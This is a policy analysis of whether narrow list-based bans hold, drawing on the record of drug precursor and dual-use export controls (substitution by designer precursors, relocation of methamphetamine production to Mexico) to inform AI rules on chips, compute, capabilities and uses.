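# Do narrow bans on AI capabilities hold? The record of chemical precursor and dual-use controls

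## How a narrow prohibition works and how it can erode

A list-based control is a legal rule that applies only to items named or described on an official list. Governments use these lists to control dangerous items that are part of ordinary trade. Some lists cover precursors, which are chemicals used to make another substance, such as an illicit drug or a chemical weapon. Others cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technologies, such as lasers, that have both civilian and military or criminal uses. The main appeal of a list is that traders can check in advance what needs permission. But anything the list omits stays legal, and some people have strong reasons to look for those omissions.

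Some recent laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) are narrow in the same way, covering only particular chips, models, abilities or uses. Few are old enough to have a track record. The chemical and dual-use lists have decades of evidence behind them, much of it from three international agreements.

Under the 1988 United Nations drug trafficking convention, governments monitor trade in chemicals listed in two tables, to keep traffickers from diverting legal supplies into drug making. Membership is close to universal. *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), lists 191 states and the EU as members. The INCB is the independent body that monitors how countries carry out the UN drug treaties.

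The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon. Its 193 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*) accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules determine what inspectors verify but do not define a chemical weapon, because that definition depends on what a chemical is intended for.

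The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is looser. Its 42 member states agree on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies. Each state then controls exports of the listed items under its own laws and decides alone whether to grant a licence. Wasil and colleagues point out that the arrangement has no inspectors and no formal enforcement powers.

### The parts of a listing

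Imagine a chemical called veltrine. Factories degrease metal with it, and drug makers have found a use for it as well. An imagined government publishes this entry:

> Veltrine, and any mixture containing more than 30 per cent veltrine by weight. No one may sell it without a licence.

A Precursor Board keeps the list. It can add, amend or delete an entry by vote after hearing evidence, and changes take effect six months later. This is a complete list-based control, with an item, a threshold above which the control applies, a duty, a body that keeps the list and a procedure for changing it.

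Lawmakers can specify a controlled chemical precisely. The Chemical Abstracts Service, an American registry, gives every substance in the open scientific literature its own number, so a list of these numbers leaves customs officers and courts little to dispute. Each entry also covers only one substance. Companies tend to prefer this precision. When the EU consulted them on a planned reform of its precursor rules, they stressed the need for "clear and unambiguous identification" of whatever the law would cover, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2025).

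The limit exists because veltrine is also found in products that raise no concern. A laboratory can easily test a product against the 30 per cent limit. The 1988 convention sets no percentage and instead exempts a mixture if nobody can easily use or recover the listed substance in it "by readily applicable means". This test fits the danger better because it depends on what a criminal could do with the product, but a shipping clerk cannot apply it by reading a label.

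Scheduling a substance means placing it on a government list that attaches duties or prohibitions to it, and the duties often stop well short of a ban. The EU sorts its scheduled drug precursors into four categories. Depending on the category, a firm may need a licence or a registration, secure premises, three years of transaction records, or official permission for imports and exports. The controls are limited because the legal trade is large. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), legal use in the EU is 10.6 million tonnes a year, in medicines, paints, fertilisers and much else. Firms spend about €22.5 million a year just on checking customers' declarations of how they intend to use the chemicals.

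The listing procedure determines how far controls lag behind criminals' use of new chemicals. Under the 1988 convention, a government or the INCB notifies the UN Secretary-General of a suspect chemical. The INCB then assesses whether criminals frequently use it to make drugs and whether the harm warrants international action, taking into account how easily criminals and legitimate users could switch to alternatives. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs may list the chemical by a two-thirds majority, and the decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it. Read literally, "frequently" means that a chemical must already be in wide criminal use before the Commission can list it, and the Commission departed from that requirement only in 2024.

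Regional law also takes time. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), assessed nine precursors in 2025, and controls on them began to apply on 18 September 2026, after a four-month transition period for industry. Changes to the Wassenaar lists also require every member's agreement. The research institute SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the lists, and that the EU and a growing number of states then adopted controls outside the arrangement. Even agreed changes have to enter domestic law. The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that the EU brought its list into line with Wassenaar's 2025 decisions in September 2026.

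### Four forms of erosion

Once the veltrine entry takes effect, drug makers may switch to an unlisted chemical that does the same job. Replacing a controlled item with an uncontrolled one in this way is called substitution. The Board can list the substitute too, but only after noticing it, gathering evidence, voting and waiting six months, and by then drug makers may be using a third chemical. Some substitutes, called designer precursors, are made specifically to replace a listed chemical and have no known legitimate use outside research. They appeared around 2010, and by 2023 they accounted for about 90 per cent of EU seizures of key precursors, according to European Commission figures.

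Reformulation means altering a product so that it falls just outside the legal description while keeping most of its usefulness. A seller who wants to keep dealing in veltrine, for example, might offer a 29 per cent mixture. A degreaser company with no criminal purpose might openly do the same to spare its customers the paperwork. If the Board lowered the limit to 10 per cent, it would catch both products, but also many floor cleaners. The convention's test of recoverability would work better here, because a 29 per cent mixture would still be covered if a buyer could easily extract the veltrine.

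Definitional drift is a growing gap between what a rule's words cover and what its drafters meant them to cover. It can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule. The veltrine entry, for example, forbids unlicensed selling. Suppose that some years later suppliers switch to renting solvents out and collecting the dirty fluid afterwards. The entry would then cover too little, because drums of pure veltrine could leave the warehouse without a sale, and so without a licence. It would also cover too much if a paint company brought out a coating that was 35 per cent veltrine but set so hard that no one could recover the chemical, because every hardware shop that stocked the coating would need a licence.

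The bodies that maintain control lists work hard at this sort of repair. In 2025 Wassenaar members updated their entries on lasers, including types common in car making and shipbuilding, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer thought had any military significance.

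Another possibility is relocation, where the controlled activity moves to another country, organisation or type of producer. If the country next door has no veltrine entry, sellers can set up there. Within one country, large licensed manufacturers may leave the market and small workshops take their place. People in drug policy often call the geographical version the balloon effect, because squeezing one place makes another swell. *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008), by the executive director of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), uses that name but adds that the swelling "may well be accompanied by an overall reduction" in the trade.

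The fixes for these problems interfere with one another. If the Board describes veltrine more broadly to cover its likely substitutes, it also covers more products that nobody meant to control. If it acts faster, it has less evidence and firms have less notice. No change of wording addresses the problem of a neighbouring country that has no list.

### What it means for a ban to hold

Whether the veltrine ban holds depends on which result counts as success. In the strongest case, drug makers stop producing the drug. In a weaker case, they produce less of it or pay more to make it. The ban may only delay them, so that output dips and then recovers once a substitute appears. In the weakest case, the same quantity of the drug reaches the street through another chemical or another country. Sales of veltrine could fall to zero in all of these cases, so sales alone can't show which one occurred.

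Controls on drug precursors work against leakage from the legal trade, but illicit drug makers can still get precursors. More than 190 countries and territories used the INCB's system of advance notices to monitor over 34,000 planned precursor shipments in 2025, according to UN News (2026). The INCB credits the system with keeping three tonnes of one fentanyl precursor out of illicit channels that year. Yet the European Commission lists the continued availability of precursors for illicit drug making as the first problem its reform has to solve, and EU authorities dismantled 379 sites producing amphetamine-type stimulants in 2023. Both findings can be true because traffickers who have trouble getting listed chemicals out of legal commerce have switched to unlisted ones, which the notices under the convention do not cover.

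Raids and seizures are hard to interpret because a rise may mean more drug making or better policing. The Commission concedes that reliable data exist only on the illegal activity that authorities uncover.

The Commission's preferred reform would ban a moderate range of designer precursors. The Commission expects this to bring a "substantial decline" in trafficking, but only for two years, judging by similar measures in the past. It plans to evaluate the new regulation after ten years. The reform would be disappointing as a permanent fix, but two years may be well worth having if the police can use the time, or if the Board, in the veltrine example, has the next entry ready when it runs out.

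Over longer periods, it is hard to know what would have happened without controls. UNODC's director put world opium production, legal and illegal, at roughly 12,600 tonnes in 2006/07, down from 41,600 a century earlier, although the world's population had more than quadrupled. Cannabis and cocaine use had risen over the same century. The director concluded that controls had contained the drug problem without solving it, and that illicit drug use might otherwise have approached the levels of tobacco and alcohol use. That may be true, but the paper cannot test the comparison, and its author was running the UN's drug office at the time.

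### Four things an AI rule can prohibit

Someone drafting an AI rule also has to choose an item to list, and there are four quite different kinds to choose from.

- **An input**, something developers need in order to build a model. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US government extended its licence requirements for exports of advanced chips.
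- **A model above a size limit**, which lawmakers usually express in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties, though not a ban, on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train.
- **A capability.** A capability ban forbids building or releasing a system able to do a specified thing, and a prominent example is still only a proposal: the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
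- **A use.** A use ban forbids using a system, or offering it, for a specified purpose, as the AI Act does with social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

Rules on chips, training compute, capabilities and uses differ in what an inspector could check. An inspector can count chips. Training compute leaves records, though the developer holds them. A capability may show up only when somebody tests for it, and a use only when somebody engages in it. Rules later in this list target the harm more directly but give a customs officer less to check. Drug precursor controls are most like rules on chips. For example, the government controls veltrine because drug makers need it, even though nobody takes it.

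The American chip rule of November 2026 partly repairs earlier controls. Requiring a licence to export chips to a country does not stop a company based there from renting time on chips elsewhere, which is the same problem as veltrine rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a designated group of countries that includes China. It has also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, from the remote-access requirement, so a rule about an input now depends partly on how that input is used.

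## Substitution: replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one

The clearest record of substitution involves the chemicals used in illicit amphetamine laboratories in Europe. The main amphetamine precursor has legal uses, and the EU has kept it in its strictest category since the 1990s. Around 2010, drug makers began switching to unlisted "designer precursors". The European Commission, in the impact assessment for its planned reform, attributes this switch to the controls on the older chemicals, so substitution is partly a sign that those controls worked.

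### One precursor and its successors

The first substitute was a close chemical relative of the listed precursor. The EU listed the substitute in late 2013, and it came under international control about a year later. Seizures of it then fell sharply.

A second substitute emerged in 2018. This time, by the Commission's account, drug makers expected a ban and quickly moved on to a third substitute before the ban came. In 2020 governments worldwide reported seizing more than 30 tonnes of the third substitute, according to the INCB's *Precursors 2021* (2022). Most of those seizures were in Europe, but Australia also reported some, the first outside the continent.

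The EU listed the second and third substitutes together in 2020, and seizures of both declined. By then the INCB was receiving reports of a fourth, closely related to the third. The EU listed the fourth in 2022 and a fifth in 2023.

Every round follows the same cycle of listing, replacement, identification and new listing, but the timing varies a lot. The second substitute emerged more than four years after the EU listed the first, while the third emerged before the EU had listed the second.

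The gap may seem long partly because the Commission's account follows only a handful of chemicals. EU authorities seized growing amounts of designer precursors in 2016 and 2017, before the second substitute emerged. Some of these may have been meant for making ecstasy, and others may have been substitute amphetamine precursors that the Commission does not date.

### What EU authorities seized, 2012 to 2023

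EU countries report their seizures to a common database. The Commission has published yearly totals for key precursors, the chemicals that provide the core of a drug's molecule. It separates designer precursors from traditional ones, which have established legal uses. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the Commission's figures.

| Year | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | Designer share |
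|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.38 | 4.58 | 80% |
| 2013 | 53.40 | 37.34 | 59% |
| 2014 | 11.67 | 3.40 | 77% |
| 2015 | 7.22 | 8.85 | 45% |
| 2016 | 15.63 | 6.56 | 70% |
| 2017 | 35.64 | 13.88 | 72% |
| 2018 | 70.29 | 10.70 | 87% |
| 2019 | 38.88 | 14.00 | 74% |
| 2020 | 36.09 | 6.51 | 85% |
| 2021 | 16.59 | 7.27 | 70% |
| 2022 | 40.79 | 6.82 | 86% |
| 2023 | 131.14 | 14.18 | 90% |

Designer precursors appear to have dominated seizures for most of the period, with the tonnage reaching a record in 2023. Their share was already 80 per cent in 2012. They made up 7.22 of 16.07 tonnes in 2015 and 131.14 of 145.32 tonnes in 2023, but this increase does not show a steady takeover, because 2015 was the low point for designer precursors and the only year in which traditional ones outweighed them.

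The Commission gives the 2023 total as 142.5 tonnes in its text, but the two numbers in its chart add up to 145.32. It does not explain the difference, which is about 2 per cent and too small to matter here.

More importantly, the "designer" category can include listed chemicals. The first substitute still counted as a designer precursor in 2014, after the EU had listed it. The table therefore shows a shift towards purpose-made chemicals, but it does not show how much of the traffic was outside the law's reach at the time. The INCB's *Precursors 2024* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It counts the substances involved in incidents, such as seizures, that governments reported to one another on the INCB's online platform. In the year to November 2024 there were 147, of which only 18 were under international control. These figures do not measure tonnage, and individual countries control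 some of the other 129 substances under their own laws.

The INCB warns that seizures also depend on how active regulators and police are. Totals can change sharply from one year to the next, and they fell from 90.74 tonnes in 2013 to 15.07 tonnes in 2014. The EU had just listed the first substitute, but a new control on one designer precursor can hardly explain the whole drop, because seizures of traditional precursors fell by 91 per cent that year and seizures of designer precursors by 78 per cent.

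EU officials have weaker powers over unlisted chemicals, so each time the EU lists another substance, they can seize more of it even if the traffic has not changed. The 2023 record came after new listings in 2020, 2022 and early 2023, which may explain some of the increase.

The Commission's estimates for 2022 give a sense of the share of precursors that authorities fail to seize. Making the amphetamine-type drugs, excluding ecstasy, that EU residents consumed that year would have taken between 181 and 362 tonnes of key precursors, depending on the production method. Authorities seized 28.94 tonnes, or between 8 and 16 per cent of that amount. For ecstasy, they seized 18.82 tonnes of key precursors, more than the 16.5 tonnes needed to make all that EU residents took. The Commission attributes this to the EU also producing synthetic drugs for the rest of the world. If it is right, the true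 volume of precursors is larger than either estimate by an unknown amount.

### Why the list runs late

Somebody has to recognise a substitute before officials can list it. Customs officers normally identify a chemical by its registry number, customs code or name. A new designer precursor often has no registry number or customs code of its own, and its name may vary between documents. It is usually also missing from the EU's general chemicals register, which covers substances that a company makes or imports at a rate of at least a tonne a year.

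Testing the chemical on the spot may not help either. Police carry handheld devices that measure how a sample scatters light and compare the result with a stored library of known substances. The devices can't identify a new chemical until someone adds it to the library. Forensic laboratories have a similar problem when they lack a verified reference sample to compare with what the police have seized. When the Commission consulted the public on its reform, 12 of the 15 public authorities that answered called the identification of substances a major problem, compared with 9 of 29 businesses.

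The Commission then adds the chemical to the EU list through a delegated act, which is secondary law that it adopts under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It has to invite public comments and notify trading partners, and then Parliament and the Council have two months to object. The Commission says this procedure "could easily take one year".

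The European Commission's latest listing fits that estimate. It covers the nine precursors that the EU's drugs agency assessed in 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) is dated 9 February 2026, and the controls began to apply on 18 September. Staffing may contribute to such delays, since the agency had the equivalent of one full-time employee working on precursors when the Commission wrote its impact assessment.

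International listing takes longer still, because each country has to change its own law afterwards. In October 2021 the United States proposed three fentanyl precursors for control under the 1988 convention. International control began in November 2022, and Argentina added the three chemicals to its national list in November 2023, just over two years after the American proposal. The INCB surveyed governments in 2021 and found that most needed roughly 6 to 15 months to apply a UN listing after formal notice. Of the 62 governments that replied, 14 had yet to control one or more of the chemicals that the UN had added to its stricter table since 2017.

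A chemical can be under legal control for years before it gets its own customs code. Two other fentanyl precursors came under international control in October 2017 but received their own codes only in January 2022. The UN listed more chemicals in December 2024, but the next official edition of the code book isn't due until 2028. Until then, the INCB is asking governments to use temporary codes voluntarily.

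### How much difference faster listing makes

The EU's proposed reform includes faster procedures for controlling new substances, according to *Fight against Drugs*, a report from eucrim, a forum on EU criminal law. A simple calculation roughly estimates how much speed alone can achieve.

Suppose that a substitute for veltrine appears and that the Precursor Board needs L months to bring it under control. Drug makers then take another s months to introduce the next substitute. One full round lasts L + s months, and an unlisted substitute is available for L of them. The share of time during which drug makers have a legal alternative is therefore

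L / (L + s)

The following numbers are invented. If L is 12 months and s is 3 months, the share is 12/15, or 80 per cent. If the Board halves its delay to 6 months, the share falls to 6/9, or 67 per cent, so drug makers would still have a legal alternative two-thirds of the time. To cut the share to 20 per cent, the Board would have to control each substitute about three weeks after it appeared.

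Faster listing achieves so little because drug makers also find replacements quickly. The share depends only on the ratio of L to s, so doubling the time drug makers need to find a replacement has the same effect as halving the Board's delay. With L at 12 and s at 6, the share is again 67 per cent. This is the main argument for listing a whole family of related chemicals at once, which removes the easy replacements in advance.

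In the amphetamine case, s seems to have changed enormously from one round to the next. If the second substitute took four years to appear after the first was listed, an unlisted substitute was available only 20 per cent of the time, even with a one-year listing delay. The third substitute appeared before the second was on the EU list, so drug makers had an unlisted substitute 100 per cent of the time. In a round like that, faster listing may achieve nothing if drug makers watch the procedure and switch earlier.

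The calculation leaves out some things that favour the Board. It measures time, not quantity, so it treats a poor substitute that few laboratories can use as equal to veltrine. It also ignores the trouble of switching, since drug makers may lose money and production each time. With s at 3, they have to switch 8 times in ten years if L is 12, and about 13 times if L is 6. But the calculation also assumes, in the Board's favour, that a listing is fully effective in every country from its first day, which is hard to believe given the record of national delays.

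### What happened to each chemical after listing

Listing did affect the listed chemicals. In the EU, seizures of the first, second and third substitutes all declined after the authorities listed them. The INCB also found that international reports of incidents involving recently listed designer precursors of amphetamine fell significantly.

This evidence is better than most seizure data. Listing a chemical gives officials more power to seize it, so seizures should have risen if the traffic had stayed the same. They fell, so drug makers probably did abandon the listed chemicals. The European Commission had a reason to stress the appearance of new substitutes, because it was making the case for a new law. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rated a draft of that case "positive with reservations" in *Impact assessment / Revision of the Drug Precursors Regulations*. But the INCB, using data from its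 own incident platform, also saw unlisted alternatives take over as each listed chemical declined.

The INCB adds that incidents sometimes began to fall soon after the listing process started, before any control applied. Drug makers most likely saw the ban coming and had a replacement ready. If so, the fall reflects how easily they could switch more than the strength of the control.

Two other amphetamine precursors that the EU listed in 2020 are an exception, because they remained highly available. The Commission says this was because they were not yet under international control, which began only in December 2024. In its 2024 report, the INCB put seizures of these two chemicals and their close relatives at almost 56 tonnes, and the amounts were rising. An EU listing may therefore restrict supply much less when other countries have not listed the same chemical.

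The best single example in favour of listing is a fentanyl precursor. In 2025, only three months after the chemical came under international control, the INCB's advance-notice system kept three tonnes of it out of illicit channels. The United Nations estimates that drug makers could have turned that amount into 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl.

That shipment was moving through declared trade, where an exporting country gives notice and an importing country can check the buyer. Designer precursors for illegal use rarely enter legitimate supply chains, as the Commission points out, so there is usually no honest exporter to send a notice. Listing one of them still lets police seize it and prosecutors bring charges, but it does not set up the routine checks that make listing effective for chemicals with a large legal market.

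None of these figures measure drug prices or drug use, so they cannot show whether the switching left people with fewer drugs. The EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) gives little reason to think it did, since it describes availability in the EU as still high for all types of drug.

### The INCB on listing one chemical at a time

The INCB supports the listing system and helps run it, which gives its criticism some weight. In the foreword to the 2021 report, its president, Jagjit Pavadia, wrote that the control system had been "very effective" in limiting the international diversion of listed precursors. But Pavadia also described the listing of individual substances as "often reactive in nature" and said it does not always keep up, because illicit manufacturers can easily replace one chemical with a closely related one. Governments that met in November 2020 to mark thirty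 years of the convention had already agreed that unlisted chemicals were the most critical challenge for precursor control.

Pavadia also warned that countries could end up with long lists of chemicals that legitimate industry hardly uses. The direct cost to companies is modest. The Commission assumes that about 1,200 licensed EU companies would each spend an hour and a half checking a new entry against their own products, at €35.65 an hour. This comes to roughly €64,000 per chemical, or €1.9 million for the 30 or so designer precursors that it expects to add if the law stays as it is. Longer lists also burden researchers, who need a licence even for small quantities of a chemical in the strictest category.

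The INCB's later reports are more pessimistic. In the foreword to *Precursors 2022* (2023), the INCB's president called the situation more complex than ever and pointed to chemicals outside international control. The 2024 report describes such chemicals as "a major source of supply" for illicit drug making. In its annual report for 2025, the INCB (2026) wrote that the wide availability of dual-use precursors had helped criminal groups exploit regulatory gaps, and that states were struggling to respond.

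The INCB still supports lists, and wrote in 2021 that adding priority chemicals to the convention's tables "remains the most effective measure to achieve global action". It objects to waiting for each new chemical to turn up in an illicit laboratory before listing it. The listing that took effect in December 2024 followed from this view. It covered 16 closely related designer precursors together, most of which no authority had ever detected. The INCB now urges governments to list groups of related chemicals in national law too. The EU's proposal to do so was still going through the legislative process in June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

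## Relocation: where production went after controls tightened

National statistics are poor at detecting relocation, because a laboratory that closes disappears from its country's figures whether or not another opens abroad. The best evidence is on methamphetamine, because researchers have tracked its price, purity and use through many rounds of precursor controls. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies of such controls, 23 of them on methamphetamine.

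### The American disruption of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government shut down a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

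The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within 18 months.

The measured effect of a ban can depend heavily on the length of the study. Suppose a ban on veltrine, an invented chemical, halves drug output for six months, and output then returns to normal. A researcher who compares average output before and after the ban will report a fall of 50 per cent with six months of post-ban data, 25 per cent with a year and about 8 per cent with three years. The researcher needs monthly figures to see that the effect has ended. Dobkin and Nicosia had monthly figures, so they could date the recovery.

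The recovery probably came more from new sources of chemicals than from production moving to another country. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) write in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that each federal restriction from the late 1980s onwards led producers to switch to sources that remained unregulated. One of those sources was cold medicine, which state governments then tried to control.

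### Pharmacy rules and imports from Mexico

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. Shops had to keep the products out of customers' reach and limit how much each person could buy. Most of these states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

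Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all states. That mattered because police had begun finding fewer laboratories nationwide before most of the laws took effect.

The laws cut the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, or about five a month in a state where police had been finding about 14. Production capacity fell by less, about 26 per cent, because small laboratories closed most often. Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence of a fall in drug use in either workplace drug tests or tests of hospital patients. They also found no rise in price or change in drug arrests, and purity, if anything, went up.

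The laboratory figure may even be too low. Some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, so they may have found a larger share of the laboratories that remained. If half of all laboratories closed and the police became 10 per cent better at finding the rest, the number found would fall by only 45 per cent.

The comparison could also be biased in the other direction. If a law pushes laboratories into a neighbouring state that has no law yet, the neighbour's count rises and the law looks more effective than it was. Every state had a law after April 2006, so the design offers little evidence on lasting effects. Dobkin and colleagues saw no recovery in the number of laboratories during the first year.

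The workplace drug tests are consistent with importers having replaced all of the lost domestic output or only a little of it. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that domestic laboratories below the largest size supplied about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. Losing 26 per cent of that output would cut the national supply by about 9 per cent. The tests could rule out a fall in use of 10 per cent or more, but perhaps not one of 9 per cent.

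Other evidence suggests that imports from Mexico replaced the lost supply. They probably made up about 53 per cent of the market in 2004, so they would have had to grow by roughly a sixth to fill the gap. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 per cent. The rise in border seizures may be close to the required growth in imports only by luck, since seizures don't measure imports directly, but both increases are consistent with replacement.

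Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, tested the import explanation directly. They too used the timing of the state laws, and conclude that the laws caused suppliers to switch to Mexican methamphetamine. By their estimates, as Giommoni and colleagues report them, the laws raised the cost of domestic production by 114 to 190 per cent. The import share rose from around 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent in areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest away.

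These imports removed between 62 and 83 per cent of the price rise that the laws would have caused. Freylejer and Orr still found that prices rose by 30 to 55 per cent, depending on distance from the border, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found almost no change. The two teams agree that production moved but disagree on whether the move cancelled the laws' whole effect on prices.

Midgette and Reuter (2024) give a third account in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, reporting that a "significant but temporary reduction in consumption" followed the federal law. This need not contradict Dobkin and colleagues, because their method discards changes common to all states. In their data, the share of hospital patients testing positive stopped rising in late 2005 and had fallen back to its 2002 level by the end of 2007. Average purity also dropped sharply in late 2005. Mexico began restricting precursor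 imports in November 2005, so the national dip may have come more from Mexican controls on large producers than from American restrictions on pharmacy sales.

Over the longer run, American production of methamphetamine almost disappeared while the American market grew. According to Midgette and Reuter, police seized 23,703 domestic laboratories in 2004 and only 890 in 2019. Large Mexican laboratories now make most of the methamphetamine Americans use, at an average purity of nearly 98 per cent. Deaths involving the drug rose by 18 per cent a year between 2009 and 2022. Midgette and Reuter suggest that the controls may have spurred innovation, because producers in Mexico invested in other methods when the old precursor became hard to get. But they also point to falling demand for cocaine and looser cannabis laws in the United States, which gave trafficking groups other reasons to move into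 methamphetamine.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker note that laboratory activity in the United States rebounded after Mexico imposed its own restrictions, so production that moves away can also return. They also studied Mississippi, which in 2010 made the cold medicines available only on prescription. The law reduced the number of small laboratories but had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine, and they think production may have moved out of the state.

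The fall in methamphetamine laboratories is a real gain for people living near them, because the process leaves toxic waste, and Dobkin and colleagues count it as a success in itself. But the controls burdened pharmacies and everyone with a cold, and there is little evidence that they achieved their aim of reducing methamphetamine use. They may also have increased other crime. Giommoni and colleagues cite d'Este's finding that larceny, burglary and aggravated assault each rose by roughly 3 per cent after the state laws.

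### From kitchen laboratories to organised groups

Czechia is the clearest European example of production passing to a different type of producer. It had 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories that EU countries reported in 2017. Small "kitchen" producers had bought cold medicines in local pharmacies until the Czech government began tightening its rules on the medicines in 2009.

Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016, with heroin as a comparison. The rules had changed gradually, so there was no single start date to test, and Petruželka and Barták used a statistical procedure that finds the dates when the average level of a series changes.

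Researchers found more organised and international groups in the market, and no fall in total arrests or in non-fatal methamphetamine intoxications. Methamphetamine arrests of foreign nationals stepped up in June 2009 and again in January 2013, and hospital cases of intoxication stepped up in November 2013.

The picture is plausible, but parts of it rest on weak data. Arrest records for 2009 were missing and Petruželka and Barták filled the gap with estimates, so a change dated to June 2009 falls in a year with no observed arrest data. Czech police made drug markets a priority in 2013, which could explain the later rise in arrests and perhaps in intoxications. The finding that producers turned to medicines from neighbouring countries comes from Petruželka's earlier work with official reports, not from these tests. The tests detect lasting shifts in an average but can miss a dip of a few months,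 so the rules may have had a brief, undetected effect.

Three sets of precursor rules took effect in Canada between January 2003 and January 2004. Methamphetamine purity in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first set and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Canadian hospital admissions rose by about 20 per cent after each of the second and third sets. Researchers suggested that large, capable organisations had replaced small producers.

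In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) doubts this explanation because other research found a growing number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada over the same period. Giommoni also finds it hard to see why three similar rules within a year would push purity in opposite directions. The Canadian data may be too noisy to show the rules' effects.

Globally, methamphetamine production has relocated while the trade has grown. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of its 2026 World Drug Report, records that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94 per cent and precursor seizures fell by 85 per cent. UNODC attributes these opposite trends partly to larger laboratories and to moves to countries with weaker controls. But countries also narrowed their definition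 of a laboratory to exclude sites used only for storage, packaging or dumping, so the true size of the fall in dismantled laboratories is unknown.

### Why 14 controls worked and 23 did not

Giommoni and colleagues divided the measures in their 26 studies into 37 interventions and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Success depended heavily on the target. Five of the 10 controls on wholesale trade worked, as did both closures of companies that were diverting chemicals, but only 7 of the 25 controls on retail sales did.

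The effective measures deprived large producers of an ingredient they could not quickly replace. After the closure of a Mexican pharmaceutical company in 2007, for example, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and the number of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35 per cent. A complete Mexican ban on the same precursors in 2008 had no measurable effect in the United States, so closing one important supplier apparently did more than banning the remaining trade.

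Some of the rules that failed covered chemicals that drug makers were not using. Others restricted only the small purchases of small producers. In the remaining cases, suppliers found another source or route. Giommoni and colleagues add that a rule on an unused chemical may still have prevented its later use as a substitute, an effect that a study of drug prices would not detect.

The count of 14 is probably too high. Giommoni and colleagues appear to count a fall in the number of laboratories as success even when price and use did not change. Oregon's 2005 rule, Mississippi's two rules and the state pharmacy laws as a group seem to be on the list mainly for that reason. Without them, the count would be 10 of the 37 interventions.

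The list also seems to count one event twice. A federal law on precursors took effect in August 1995, within months of the company closure that Dobkin and Nicosia studied. Hospital admissions in California fell by 48 per cent in the study of the law and by 50 per cent in the study of the closure. Dobkin and colleagues treat the two studies as evidence about the same shortage, but in the review they count as evidence of two separate successes.

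Nearly half of the 26 studies, and many of the most striking results, come from one team led by James Cunningham (not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study). The team uses interrupted time series analysis, which projects the trend from before a rule forward and measures how far later figures depart from it. Researchers using this method can wrongly attribute to the rule any change that happens to begin at the same time. They can also mistake a pause for a lasting fall if the data end before the market recovers.

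Giommoni's critique of the team's work shows how this could happen. The team reported that a 2006 American rule on a cocaine-processing chemical doubled the price of cocaine and cut past-year use by 32 per cent, with little recovery seven or eight years later. The team assumed the effect began at once, but cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the field to American streets, so an immediate effect on street prices is hard to explain.

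Colombia had also changed its strategy in 2006 to focus on disrupting production and trafficking. By 2009, cocaine seizures there had risen by 60 per cent and laboratory closures by 26 per cent. Even if there was a lasting fall in supply, the chemical rule may therefore have contributed little to it. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is whether markets in other countries that buy South American cocaine show the same disruption.

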